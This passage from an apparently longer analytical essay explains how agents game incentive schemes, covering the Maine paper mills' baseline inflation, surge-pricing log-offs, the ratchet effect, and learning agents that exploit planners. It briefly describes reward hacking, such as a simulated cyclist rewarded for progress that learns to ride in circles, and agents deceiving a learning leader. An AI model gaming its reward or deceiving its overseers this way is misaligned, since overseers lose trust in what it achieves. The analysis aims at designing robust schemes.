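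The researchers tested this in a pre-registered experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Their smartphone app recorded how people used their phones and paid them rewards based on that use, much as lenders in developing countries set credit limits from phone records. They first offered randomly assigned payments for changing particular behaviours, such as making more calls in a week, and used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to change than simple averages.

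An experiment offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if an app guessed that they were, for example, high earners or intelligent, and varied how much each person knew about the rule the app used to guess. When people learned the rule, standard models lost 23% of their predictive performance on average, while models that allowed for manipulation lost about 8%.

So a planner can publish its rule and still keep most of its accuracy, at least when it can first run an experiment to measure how hard each behaviour is to change. But the participants were playing for small prizes over a short period. A borrower whose livelihood depends on a loan would look harder for ways round the rule, and might find some that the experiment didn't measure. The model also assumes that the behaviours don't affect the outcome, so it doesn't suit a planner that wants people to change. The river planner, for example,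 wants farms to cut nitrogen, even if they do it only to look clean.

Manipulation can occasionally improve predictions. It did in some of the simulations, because the people the policymaker wanted to select found a behaviour easier to change than the others did. The same would happen at the school if the parents who care most about education were also the least reluctant to buy books.

### Why inflating a baseline nearly always pays

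A planner that pays for a reduction has to decide what to measure the reduction from, and it often uses the agent's own past. Suppose it sets the baseline at an agent's average use over ten earlier days, then pays $p$ for each unit below the baseline on each of $k$ later days. The agent normally uses whatever amount suits it best, so a small departure costs it little. Using $x$ units too many costs $(c/2)x^2$ a day, or $10(c/2)x^2$ over the ten days. It raises the baseline by $x$, which earns $px$ on every paid day. The agent's profit is

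$$kpx-5cx^2,$$

and it is largest at

$$x=\frac{kp}{10c}.$$

This is above zero whenever the planner pays anything. Because the agent starts from its best level of use, the first unit of waste costs almost nothing, while the first unit of extra baseline earns the full $kp$. The profit at the best $x$ is $k^2p^2/(20c)$. Averaging over forty days instead of ten cuts the profit to a quarter, but no finite window removes it. Removing it takes something outside the formula, such as a likely fine larger than the profit, or equipment that already runs at its limit.

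An inflated baseline costs the planner money and makes the scheme look successful, but it doesn't weaken the incentive to cut, since each further unit cut still earns $p$.

### The Maine paper mills

Two paper mills in Maine found such a profit in 2007. ISO New England, which runs the region's power grid, paid large customers to draw less electricity from the grid on weekdays between 7 am and 6 pm. It set a new customer's baseline at the customer's average draw over the first five business days after approving it for the programme. In an example from the *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which polices the US wholesale electricity markets, a customer with a baseline of 19 megawatts (MW) that drew 16 MW received payment for 3 MW.

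The mill in the town of Lincoln generated some of its own power and bought the rest. Shortly before 7 am on each of the five days, it turned its generator down by about 3 MW and bought the difference from the grid, then turned the generator back up at 6 pm. This cost about $10,000, according to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the mill. The mill then went back to its normal routine and collected payments for a reduction of about 3 MW that it never made. ISO New England paid $5,015 for the first day. At that rate, the mill recovered its costs in three days, even after an intermediary kept 15% of the payments.

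The mill at Rumford did the same on a larger scale, on the advice of the energy consultant Richard Silkman. The mill normally generated almost all of its own electricity. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Silkman's firm, the mill's draw during the five baseline days rose to 30–45 MW at 7 am and dropped to 5–10 MW at 6 pm. Silkman told the mill it would earn back the cost within a week. The figures below come from the Lincoln order and from FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) with Rumford.

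| | Lincoln | Rumford |
|---|---|---|
| Own generation held back on baseline days | about 3 MW | 30–40 MW |
| Cost of the extra grid power | about $10,000 | about $120,000 |
| Payments the mill received | $379,016 | $2,836,419 |
| Paid out by New England's electricity customers | $445,901 | $3,336,965 |
| Civil penalty | $5 million | $10 million |

Lincoln earned about 38 times what it spent, and Rumford about 24 times. The baseline lasted so long because ISO New England, which updated each baseline daily from recent use, skipped any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to reduce. Without that exception, a customer that really cut its use would have lost its payments as its baseline fell. But the mills offered reductions every weekday at the lowest price allowed, $50 per megawatt-hour, which was almost always below the market price. ISO New England accepted nearly every offer,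 so the baselines hardly moved for six months. The mills were therefore choosing $k$ in the formula as well as $x$.

Lincoln's few mistakes show how fragile its inflated baseline was. On seven days it had no accepted offer, mostly because it missed the deadline. By February 2008 its baseline had fallen from 19.39 to 17.73 MW, about halfway back to its normal 16 MW.

To fix the problem, ISO New England raised the lowest permitted offer from $50 to $121 within days in February 2008, and Lincoln had no offer accepted after that. Customers whose offers are rejected more often have their baselines updated more often. The higher minimum also excluded honest customers who could have made a real reduction for less than $121.

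### Was it fraud?

FERC put its allegations to Rumford in an *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalty* (2012) and to Lincoln on the same day. Lincoln agreed that it had turned its generator down but denied fraud, arguing that no rule had forbidden it and that nobody had told it how to treat its own generation. It also argued that the generator had been reducing the mill's demand on the grid all along, so turning it down only revealed what the mill would draw without it, and that the programme ought to reward the difference.

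FERC replied that customers only had to operate as usual while their baseline was set. A mill that would run its generator with or without payment may not shut it down to set a baseline. FERC also held that conduct can be fraudulent without breaking any specific rule. Although the meters were accurate throughout, it treated each daily offer as a false claim that the mill was willing to reduce its draw.

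Both sides were arguing about what the mill would have done without the programme. Any payment for a reduction depends on that, and no meter records it. The same problem arises in a much larger case. In April 2026, FERC ordered American Efficient to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million. It found that the company had collected payments from two grid operators for an energy-efficiency project that did not reduce energy use. If the company doesn't pay, FERC has to bring a civil action in a federal district court (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion*, 2026).

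Fines were a weak deterrent for the mills, because a mill that foresaw in 2007 how the cases would end would still have found the scheme tempting. Rumford's parent company had filed for bankruptcy along with the mill, and FERC accepted $3,036,419 in place of the full penalty, only $200,000 more than the mill had received. Lincoln refused to pay, FERC sued, and the mill went bankrupt before a court had ruled on the merits. Both mills eventually admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. Silkman and his firm settled for a total of just under $1.5 million in November 2020, thirteen years after the baseline days.

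### Paying for progress without paying for cycles

A baseline scheme pays for improvement, and an agent can create an improvement by first making things worse. Researchers who train software agents by reward have met the same problem. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell describe a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for moving towards its goal and not penalised for moving away. It learned to ride in small circles.

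Their repair is to attach a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$ of the world, and to pay for each move from $s$ to $s'$ only the amount

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor. Suppose that a field can be clean or dirty, with $\Phi=€1{,}000$ for clean and 0 for dirty, and that $\gamma=0.9$. The table compares these potential-based payments with a simple bounty for cleaning up.

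| Move in one year | Bounty for cleaning up | Potential-based payment |
|---|---|---|
| Clean to dirty | 0 | −€1,000 |
| Dirty to clean | €1,000 | €900 |
| Stay clean | 0 | −€100 |
| Stay dirty | 0 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a farm with a clean field can make a mess this year and clean it up next year. Discounted to today, this cycle earns the farm €900, and the farm can repeat it for ever. Under the potential-based payments, the cycle brings −1,000 + 0.9 × 900 = −€190. Leaving the field clean for two years brings −100 − 0.9 × 100, which is also −€190. The cycle therefore earns no more than leaving the field clean, and the farm still has to pay for the work. The same is true of cycles of any length, because each potential between the first and last is added once and subtracted once.

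Because the payments cancel out, they also cannot give a farm a reason to clean a dirty field if it has none of its own. The farm receives €900 for cleaning up, then pays €100 for each year the field stays clean, and those yearly payments add up to the same €900 in today's money. Ng, Harada and Russell wanted hints that would speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, and they proved that payments of this form never change it.

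A planner that wants to change behaviour can drop $\gamma$ from the formula and pay $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. The farm then receives €1,000 for cleaning up, keeps it for as long as the field stays clean, and pays it back if the field gets dirty. The farm still can't profit from the payments by dirtying the field and cleaning it again, because dirtying it costs €1,000 now and cleaning it returns the same €1,000 a year later, when it is worth less.

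For this the planner must observe the state of the field before and after every move, not just the clean-up. It also has to know who caused each change, which is hard when two farms drain into one river, and be able to collect the charge. The record must start before the agent can profit from it, since a farm that dirties its field the day before the first inspection gets paid for cleaning it. At Lincoln the record started too late. ISO New England began recording the mill's hourly use for the programme only after approving the mill, so it had no earlier days to compare with. It did have night readings, though. The mill normally used about the same power around the clock, but on each baseline day its draw jumped by 3 MW at 7 am and fell back at 6 pm.

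### Why a constant share is hard to exploit

The repaid bounty charges and pays at the same rate. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Gabriel Carroll, 2015) gives a different reason to prefer constant rates, which is that they protect a planner that doesn't know everything the agent could do. In Carroll's model, the planner knows some of the agent's possible actions, but the agent may have others, so the planner judges each contract by the worst that could happen.

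Suppose the planner knows one action, which produces output worth 100 and costs the agent 25. It offers the agent a share $\alpha$ of whatever it produces. The agent can always take the known action and earn $100\alpha-25$, so it will choose something else only if that earns it at least as much. Its pay is $\alpha$ times the average output $\bar y$, so

$$\alpha\,\bar y\ \ge\ 100\alpha-25,\qquad\text{and the planner keeps}\qquad (1-\alpha)\,\bar y\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\left(100-\frac{25}{\alpha}\right).$$

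The guarantee is highest at $\alpha=\tfrac12$, where the planner keeps at least 25 whatever actions the agent comes up with. Carroll proved that no contract of any other shape guarantees more.

Suppose the planner instead pays a bonus of 50 for any output of 60 or more. The known action earns the agent 50 − 25 = 25. But the agent may discover a free trick that produces exactly 60 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. The trick earns it a little over 25 on average, so it switches, and the planner keeps only about 5 on average. With a constant share of output, the agent can't raise its own pay without raising output.

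The proof assumes that neither side minds risk, that the agent never has to pay the planner, and that the planner has no idea which unknown actions are likely. A planner with a reasonable idea of what agents might try could do better on average with another contract. The most important assumption here is that the planner pays on the output it actually values. Hill Farm already faced a constant rate per tonne, but it disguised forty tonnes as ammonium because the rate applied to the gauge reading. A constant share therefore protects the planner only as far as the measure reflects the condition of the river.

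Under the assumption that the agent never pays, the planner also can't impose the charge that makes cycles worthless. It could instead hold back part of each payment to a farm as a deposit, and keep the deposit if the field gets dirty again.

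## Holding out until the payment rises

An agent that inflates its baseline has to do something extra before it can collect. Hill Farm can also gain by doing nothing, if it turns down €2,000 a tonne and waits for a better price. The tactic works only on a planner that takes a refusal to mean that it has offered too little. Many learned planners do take it that way, because they move their payments in whatever direction should bring more cooperation. (The ratchet effect, in which agents hold back today because good results would bring harder terms tomorrow, is a close relative.)

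Three learned schemes, published between 2018 and 2022, show how the price comes to rise.

### A planner that looks one learning step ahead

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, studied two learning agents in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 4 and the other got 0. After seeing their moves, a planner could add up to 3 to each player's payoff or subtract up to 3.

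Ordinary reinforcement learning suits this planner badly. Its payments change what the players learn, so their effect on the group shows up only later. Baumann and colleagues therefore made the planner predict the players' next learning step. Let $\theta_i$ be the settings that determine player $i$'s behaviour, $V_i$ its payoff from the game, $P_i$ the payments it can expect and $\beta$ the size of its learning steps. The planner assumes that

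$$\Delta\theta_i=\beta\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\left(V_i+P_i\right),$$

so each player moves in the direction that raises its total payoff fastest. The planner then changes its own settings $\eta$ to raise the group's welfare $W=V_1+V_2$ as it will stand after that step:

$$\Delta\eta\;\propto\;\sum_i \beta\left(\nabla_\eta\nabla_{\theta_i}P_i\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_i}W.$$

The last factor measures how much the group gains when player $i$ changes its behaviour. The bracket measures how much a change in the payments would shift that player's next step.

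By the end of training, the chance that both players cooperated had fallen to 0.004% without the planner and reached 98.7% with it. The planner first rewarded cooperation. Once defection was rare, fines became cheaper than rewards, and the planner's payments shrank towards zero. When Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off and let the players continue, mutual cooperation fell to 0.48%. When they did the same in a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best response to a cooperator, it stayed at 99.6%.

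The players in these experiments fitted the planner's assumption exactly. Each had a single number that set its chance of cooperating, and moved it by plain gradient steps. To see what another kind of player could do, suppose that the planner directly sets a payment $m$ for cooperating, and that the player cooperates with probability $p$. With these payoffs, and leaving aside a small charge that the planner bears for paying, the rule becomes

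$$\Delta m\;\propto\;p^2(1-p)^2.$$

The formula does not account for whether the last increase in the payment worked. The payment rises fastest for a player that cooperates half the time and hardly changes for one that always refuses. A player that wants more money should therefore cooperate about half the time, so that it looks like a learner that a slightly higher payment would persuade.

A player that wavers is penalized, because the same rule lowers the payment for defecting just as quickly, until it becomes a fine. At the limit of 3, a player that defects half the time receives 3 when it cooperates and loses 3 when it defects, so the payments cancel out. To profit, it must then cooperate all the time and collect until the planner's charge brings the payment down again. Baumann and colleagues did not test such a player, though they remark that agents may have reason to hide their inner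 workings.

### Agents that learn to pay each other

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, did without a planner. Each agent in their system, LIO, learns how to act and, separately, how much to pay the others for what they do. A paying agent $i$ chooses its payment settings $\eta_i$ to solve

$$\max_{\eta_i}\;V_i(\hat\theta)-\alpha\,C_i,\qquad \hat\theta_j=\theta_j+\beta\,\nabla_{\theta_j}(V_j+P_j),$$

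where $C_i$ is the total that it pays out and $\alpha$ sets how much this counts. The recipients' step has the same form as before. But the payer now pursues its own payoff instead of the group's, and it waits until the recipients have taken their step and judges its payments by how they then behave.

The main test was the Escape Room, a small game in which one player must pull a lever, at a cost of 1, before another can leave by the door and win 10. Ordinary learners never solved it. Two LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9, because the one at the door learned to pay the one at the lever. In a harder game, Cleanup, one agent cleaned a river so that apples would grow, and the other picked the apples and paid the cleaner. Late in training, the apple picker also paid a scripted partner that fired its cleaning beam and missed. Yang and colleagues suspect that it had forgotten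 how to tell a miss from successful cleaning, since its real partner no longer missed.

A LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner in a prisoner's dilemma defected and paid the learner to cooperate. In that game, cooperating with a defector gives the learner a payoff 1 lower than defecting would, so it cooperates as soon as the payment exceeds 1. It then ends up with about what it would have had if both had defected, and the LIO agent keeps nearly all the gain.

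A recipient that doesn't give in as easily could reverse this. In the two-player Escape Room, any payment between 1 and 10 leaves both players better off than staying in the room. A gradient learner starts to pull the lever at just over 1, whereas a stubborn one could refuse anything below 9. The experiment limits this by capping payments at 2, which the researchers chose so that a payment could outweigh the cost of pulling. They did not test a recipient that holds out. They state that LIO assumes recipients cannot reject a payment, and suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some. They leave open how to stop agents from using payments to exploit each other.

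### A central planner with the same foresight

In 2022, Yang and colleagues gave LIO's method to a central planner. It follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\eta J=\sum_i\left(\nabla_\eta\hat\theta_i\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\hat\theta_i}W-\nabla_\eta\psi,$$

where $J$ is welfare less the cost of payments $\psi$. The first factor runs back through each agent's latest learning step, so the planner needs to see the agents' settings and gradients, or to fit a model that imitates them. In comparisons with the 2018 planner, the older method became numerically unstable once the games lasted several moves.

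In the five-player Escape Room, where two players must pull the lever, the new planner found the best solution. It paid two players just over 1 each to pull it, and the other three won 10 each. After subtracting the cost of pulling and the payments, the planner's total is about $30-2-2=26$. A planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in one run out of eight.

The players at the lever get almost nothing while the others win 10, so they have a strong reason to ask for more. But one player refusing achieves little, because the planner can pay someone else. Four of the five would have to refuse to keep the lever up. If they pushed the payment to the planner's limit of 2, the planner's total would drop from 26 to 24. Competition between the agents and the cap on payments protect this planner. Yang and colleagues ran it only with agents that learn by gradient steps, so they did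 not test whether agents would refuse together.

Such learners could hardly have discovered holding out anyway, because they maximise the reward of one episode, as the AI Economist's workers do, and the price changes between episodes. The LIO work similarly explains that ordinary learners rarely learn to give payments because the benefit arrives many episodes later. The planners also look only one learning step ahead, so they cannot account for how a higher offer to an agent that refuses now will teach it to refuse later.

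### How patient a holdout has to be

Take the prisoner's dilemma from 2018 again, with payoffs of 3, 4, 1 and 0. Cooperating costs a player 1, whatever the other player does. Suppose that the planner offers each player 1.25 for cooperating and adds 0.25 to a player's offer each time it refuses, up to a limit of 3. A player that accepts keeps its price from then on. (The figures are invented.)

Let $s$ be what the offer leaves a player after its cost of 1, and $d$ the rise after a refusal. Accepting now is worth $s/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the player's discount factor. Refusing once and then accepting is worth $\gamma(s+d)/(1-\gamma)$. One more refusal therefore pays if

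$$\gamma>\frac{s}{s+d}.$$

At the opening offer, $s$ and $d$ are both 0.25, so any player with $\gamma$ above 0.5 refuses at least once. Each rise makes the next refusal less attractive, because the player gives up more by waiting. The last refusal, which raises the offer from 2.75 to 3, is worthwhile only if $\gamma$ is above 0.875.

A player with $\gamma=0.9$ refuses seven times and then collects 3 a round instead of 1.25. Because $\gamma$ applies to each round, players discount later payments less when rounds are short, which makes holding out more worthwhile. A firm that discounts money by 5% a year and faces a new offer every week has a weekly $\gamma$ above 0.99.

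The table gives a player's total discounted payoff at $\gamma=0.9$, counting both the game and the payments.

| | Other player accepts at once | Other player holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts at once | 42.5 | 26.8 |
| Holds out for seven rounds | 49.6 | 33.9 |

Holding out gains a player about 7 whether or not the other player does the same. But if both hold out, each ends up with 33.9 instead of 42.5, because seven rounds of mutual defection lose them more than the higher payments bring in. This makes the choice to hold out a second prisoner's dilemma, on top of the one the planner was trying to solve.

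A single spell of refusing earns a player less if the planner lowers its offer again once cooperation is secure, as the 2018 planner did. The player then has to start refusing again to bring the offer back up.

### Players that act only if another player pays

When the money comes from another player instead of a planner, a holdout needs someone who will pay. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, let each of $N$ agents give away some of its reward. If agent $i$ gives $g_i$, its payoff changes by

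$$\sigma_i=-g_i+\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}g_j.$$

Gifts change the agents' rewards by amounts that add up to zero across the group. If the agents play the game only once, a gift lowers the giver's reward by $g_i$ and cannot influence what the others have already chosen, so giving nothing is always better. This means no agent can hold out for a gift. Wang and colleagues prove that gifts add no new pure equilibria, which are outcomes where every agent picks a definite action and none gains by changing its own. Each old equilibrium remains an equilibrium with gifts of zero.

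Gifts could still affect what agents learned during training. In a stag hunt, hunting together earned each player 2 and foraging earned 1, but a lone hunter lost 6. Agents that could give gifts of 10 ended up hunting together in 21.4% of runs, compared with 8.6% without gifts. Gifts made while the agents were still exploring reduced the risk of hunting alone. When a lone hunter lost only 2, gifts made agents slightly less likely to end up hunting together.

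Wang and colleagues point out that repeated play can add equilibria in which an agent's behaviour depends on receiving a gift. Suppose that two players, A and B, meet in this stag hunt again and again with no known end. B hunts as long as A has given it $g$ in every earlier round, and otherwise forages for ever. If A keeps paying, it gets $2-g$ a round. If A stops, it gets 2 once and then 1 a round, since hunting alone would be ruinous. Paying is at least as good if

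$$g\le\gamma.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, B can extract up to 0.9 of the 1 that A gains from hunting together, although B would have gained from hunting even without payment. The more A values future hunts, the more B can demand. In Wang and colleagues' ten-round repeated stag hunt, gifts raised the rate of hunting together from 0% to 19.7%. They call their results for repeated games preliminary, and the figure doesn't show whether either agent had learned to demand gifts.

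### When it pays to pay another learner

Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, study people who use software agents to play games for them. Each user first fixes how much their agent will pay the others after each outcome, and the agents then play many rounds. Kolumbus and colleagues assume only that each agent's average regret, measured against the best fixed action in hindsight, shrinks to zero.

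In one prisoner's dilemma, both agents learn to defect and each user gets 1/3. If only the second agent cooperates, the first user gets 2 and the second gets 0. The first user can therefore have her agent pay the second agent slightly more than 1/3 whenever it cooperates, and the second agent learns to cooperate. The first user's payoff rises from 1/3 to almost 5/3, while the second user's rises only slightly above 1/3.

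More generally, let $x$ be the pattern of play that the agents reach without payments, and $y$ a particular outcome that user $i$ would prefer. User $i$ gains by paying the others to reach $y$ when

$$w(y)-w(x)>\sum_{j\neq i}\left[u_j^{\mathrm{BR}}(y)-u_j(x)\right],$$

where $w$ is the total payoff of all players, $u_j(x)$ is what player $j$ gets now, and $u_j^{\mathrm{BR}}(y)$ is what $j$ could get by best responding to the others' play in $y$. The whole group's gain has to cover what the other players would need to make them stay at $y$. In the example, the left side is $2-\tfrac23=\tfrac43$ and the right side is zero. Kolumbus and colleagues show that some user gains from paying whenever the agents would otherwise settle on a lower total than some pure equilibrium offers. In two-player games, neither user ends up worse off than without payments, because a user can have the agent hand unwanted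 money back.

The payer does so well because the other agent accepts any payment that covers its cost. The second user could change that by telling her agent that cooperating costs 1 instead of 1/3. The agent would refuse to cooperate unless the payment exceeded 1, and the first user would still gain by paying it. Kolumbus and colleagues cite earlier work on users who misreport their preferences to their own agents, but users in their model choose only payments. The payment policies also stay fixed during play, so an agent can't raise the payment by refusing.

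Payments between agents can also defeat a scheme that someone else runs. Suppose two bidders value an item at 1 and 0.5 in a repeated first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. Without payments between the bidders, a common class of learning agents drives the price to about 0.5. According to Kolumbus and colleagues, the higher-value bidder does best by paying the other 0.25 whenever it bids zero. The higher-value bidder's profit then rises from 0.5 to about 0.56, the lower-value bidder gets 0.25 instead of nothing, and the seller's revenue falls to less than half of what it was without payments.

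In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the seller's revenue can fall to zero, and the weaker bidders get almost nothing for not competing. The stronger user commits her agent to paying the others a huge sum if it bids anything but its true value. Her agent therefore always bids its true value, so the others can't win at a profit. They then accept a tiny payment to bid zero, because refusing it would gain them nothing. Software agents already make similar payments in blockchain markets, where trading bots pay to have their transactions carried out first.

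### Drivers who log off together

Ride-hailing companies raise drivers' pay when riders outnumber available drivers, a practice known as surge pricing. In May 2019, the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers were causing these surges themselves at Reagan National Airport (*Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*). Between 120 and 150 drivers would fill a parking lot outside the airport, and several times a night they switched off their apps together for a minute or two, so the companies' software registered a shortage of drivers. One driver told the station that the group did this five minutes before planes landed and switched back on when the surge had reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19 (Youn, 2019, *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*).

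Logging off for two minutes costs a driver very little. Lyft said that most of its drivers earn about $20 an hour, so two minutes is worth about 67 cents. If a successful log-off adds $10 to a fare, the tactic breaks even when it works one time in fifteen. No driver could raise the price alone, so the drivers needed a shared signal, and they used the flight schedule.

The evidence consists mainly of the drivers' own accounts. Uber said the behaviour was neither widespread nor allowed, and that it had technical safeguards. Digital Trends' *Uber drivers reportedly triggering higher fares through Surge Club* reported that drivers elsewhere in the United States described the same practice. Lior Zalmanson, a researcher at the University of Haifa, told ABC News that his team had found drivers trying to coordinate in 2016 and 2017 by avoiding certain areas.

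The drivers saw this as bargaining. They complained that Uber kept 35% to 40% of fares, and Drive United, an informal drivers' union, said the drivers were working together within the companies' terms. The tactic still fits the definition of gaming, because the companies pay a surge to bring more drivers to waiting riders, and these drivers were already at the airport.

### Why additive surge discourages picking trips

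Individual drivers can also refuse strategically, by turning down particular trips. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) analyses this for the two common forms of surge pay. Multiplicative surge multiplies the whole fare, so the bonus grows with the length of the trip. Additive surge adds the same sum to every trip, with some adjustment for very long ones. Nazerzadeh also worked at Uber, and the paper's theory informed Uber's switch to additive surge.

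Suppose a driver normally earns 50 cents a minute and a surge is about to end (the figures are invented). A request arrives for a six-minute trip, and the driver expects a request for a forty-minute trip two minutes later. Waiting for the long trip and driving it would take 42 minutes. If he takes the short trip instead, the surge will be over when he finishes, and he will earn the normal rate for the remaining 36 minutes.

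| Surge pay | Takes the short trip, then normal work | Refuses it and waits for the long trip |
|---|---|---|
| Fares doubled | $6 + $18 = $24 | $40 |
| $10 added to each trip | $13 + $18 = $31 | $30 |

When fares double, the driver should refuse the short trip, because a long one keeps paying the high rate after the surge ends. With a flat bonus, he has no reason to refuse. Multiplicative surge also tempts drivers to turn down long trips in quiet periods, since they might miss a surge while driving. Garg and Nazerzadeh prove that multiplicative pay is not incentive compatible when surges come and go, meaning that drivers don't always earn the most by accepting every trip. They derive an incentive-compatible pay formula, which additive surge closely approximates. Additive surge also valued trips more accurately than multiplicative surge in data from the ride-hailing service RideAustin.

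Their model assumes that a driver can't affect the surge, which is reasonable for one driver in a large city but not for 150 drivers in one parking lot. The drivers at Reagan National quoted their surges in dollars, not multiples, so they were probably already receiving additive pay. A flat bonus removes the reason to prefer one trip to another, but drivers still gain by creating a surge.

### Offers that don't reward refusal

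The simplest remedy is an offer that never rises after a refusal. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma this sets $d$ to zero, and the condition for refusing becomes $\gamma>1$, which no player meets. But a planner with a fixed offer can't discover that it has offered too little.

Suppose each round of an agent's cooperation is worth 4 to the planner. Cooperating costs half the agents 1 per round and the other half 2, and the planner can't tell them apart. An agent accepts any offer that covers its cost, then keeps receiving that price. If the planner always offers 2, every agent accepts and the planner earns 2 per agent per round. If it always offers 1, only the half with the lower cost accepts, and the planner earns an average of 1.5 per agent per round.

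The planner could instead start low and raise its offer to 2 after $k$ refusals. A cheap agent that sees this coming will accept at the start only if the first offer is at least $1+\gamma^k$, which leaves it as well off as waiting. If the planner is as patient as the agents, it earns on average

$$\tfrac12\left(3-\gamma^k\right)+\tfrac12\gamma^k\times 2=1.5+0.5\,\gamma^k.$$

This is less than 2 for any delay, so the planner should offer 2 at once. If 80% of the agents were cheap, the sum would be $2.4-0.4\gamma^k$, and the planner should offer 1 and never raise it. A fixed offer is better than a rising one in both cases.

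If the agents are myopic, however, the low-cost half accepts 1 immediately, and the planner offers 2 to the rest in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the planner earns $1.5+0.9=2.4$, more than with either fixed offer. Raising the offer after a refusal is therefore a good policy against the gradient learners on which the three schemes were trained, but a poor one against agents that look ahead.

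Capping the payment keeps some of the flexibility. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, when the cap is lowered from 3 to 1.5, even the most patient player refuses only once. A capped payment won't persuade agents whose real cost exceeds the cap, so the planner needs some idea of costs before it starts. The planner can also base each agent's offer on the other agents' responses, so that refusing raises only the others' pay. This protects against a single agent holding out, but not against a group that refuses together.

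Fines for refusal are effective when the planner can impose them, as in the 2018 experiments. A ride-hailing company has less power. Gizmodo reported that Uber may log out drivers who consistently decline trips, but this is little threat to drivers who log themselves out.

Uber and Lyft could instead make surge pay respond more slowly. If a shortage had to last twenty minutes before pay rose, a driver would give up about $6.67 of working time for a $10 bonus, and all the drivers in the lot would have to hold out together for ten times as long. Drivers who expect to wait for hours anyway might still do it. And in a real shortage, riders would wait twenty minutes before higher pay began to bring in more drivers.

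## Acting like a different type of agent

A holdout tries to raise the price the planner pays agents of its own type. An agent can also seek the terms the planner reserves for another type. Hill Farm doubled its rate by passing as a high-cost farm.

To imitate another type, an agent has to act against its own preferences until the planner misclassifies it, and often for longer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much better the other type's terms are and how long the planner keeps offering them. Economists studied this trade-off in factories long before learned planners existed.

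### The ratchet effect

Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, describes a well-known problem of Soviet planning. A factory that met or exceeded its target got a higher target in later years, so its manager had less reason to exceed the current one. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls the use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. To keep their targets low, workers or firms produce less than they could, which is called the ratchet effect.

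Suppose the river planner pays Hill Farm €2,000 for each tonne it cuts beyond the amount it cut last year, and charges it €2,000 for each tonne it falls short. A myopic farm cuts ten tonnes. A farm with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 sees that an extra tonne earns €2,000 now but raises next year's target by a tonne, which costs €1,800 in today's money. The extra tonne is therefore worth only €200, so the farm cuts one tonne instead of ten.

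The effect is weaker if the target moves slowly. If the planner closes only a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap between the old target and the latest result each year, the farm keeps this share of the bonus:

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$ the share is about 53%, and Hill Farm cuts a little over five tonnes.

Weitzman's firm faces a fixed rule for revising its targets. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied a planner that cannot commit to such a rule and revises the whole scheme after seeing what the firm does. Firms still underproduce to avoid harder terms later. If the planner promised to ignore what it learned, firms would have no reason to hold back, but it would be tempted to break that promise, because once it knows that Hill Farm's costs are low, paying more than €2,000 a tonne looks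 like waste.

*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) shows that no first-year scheme can make every farm reveal its costs if the planner updates its terms afterwards. The reason is easiest to see with many farms whose costs differ only slightly. A farm that copies its slightly costlier neighbour loses almost nothing this year, because it moves only a little away from its own best choice. Next year it gains much more than it lost, because it looks costlier. Some farms with different costs therefore behave alike, which economists call pooling.

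In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) tested the ratchet effect in a laboratory experiment over several periods, in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. The effect was substantial without competition in the labour market, but competition nearly eliminated it, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. A likely reason is that workers who have shown high ability can take that reputation to another employer. Agents dealing with a tax authority or a river planner usually have no other offer to take.

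### Which outcomes a follower can bring about

Researchers have studied the same behaviour more generally in Stackelberg games, where a leader that does not know the follower's payoffs tries out commitments and learns from the responses. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), Jiarui Gan and colleagues describe a follower that consistently acts as if it had another type's payoffs. The leader then learns the best strategy against the imitated type rather than the actual follower.

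Georgios Birmpas and colleagues, in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020), treat the choice of a false type as an optimisation problem. The follower chooses the outcome that gives it the highest true payoff among all those it can deceive the leader into learning. They give an example in which the benefit of deceiving the leader can be arbitrarily large.

A leader that knows its own payoffs still has some protection. Let $u^L(x,j)$ be its payoff when it commits to $x$ and the follower responds with $j$. The leader's maximin payoff is

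$$\max_x\min_j u^L(x,j),$$

the most that it can secure whatever the follower does. Whatever type the follower pretends to be, it must respond to each commitment somehow, and no response to the leader's safest commitment can push the leader below this figure. A leader that optimises against a false type therefore never ends up with less.

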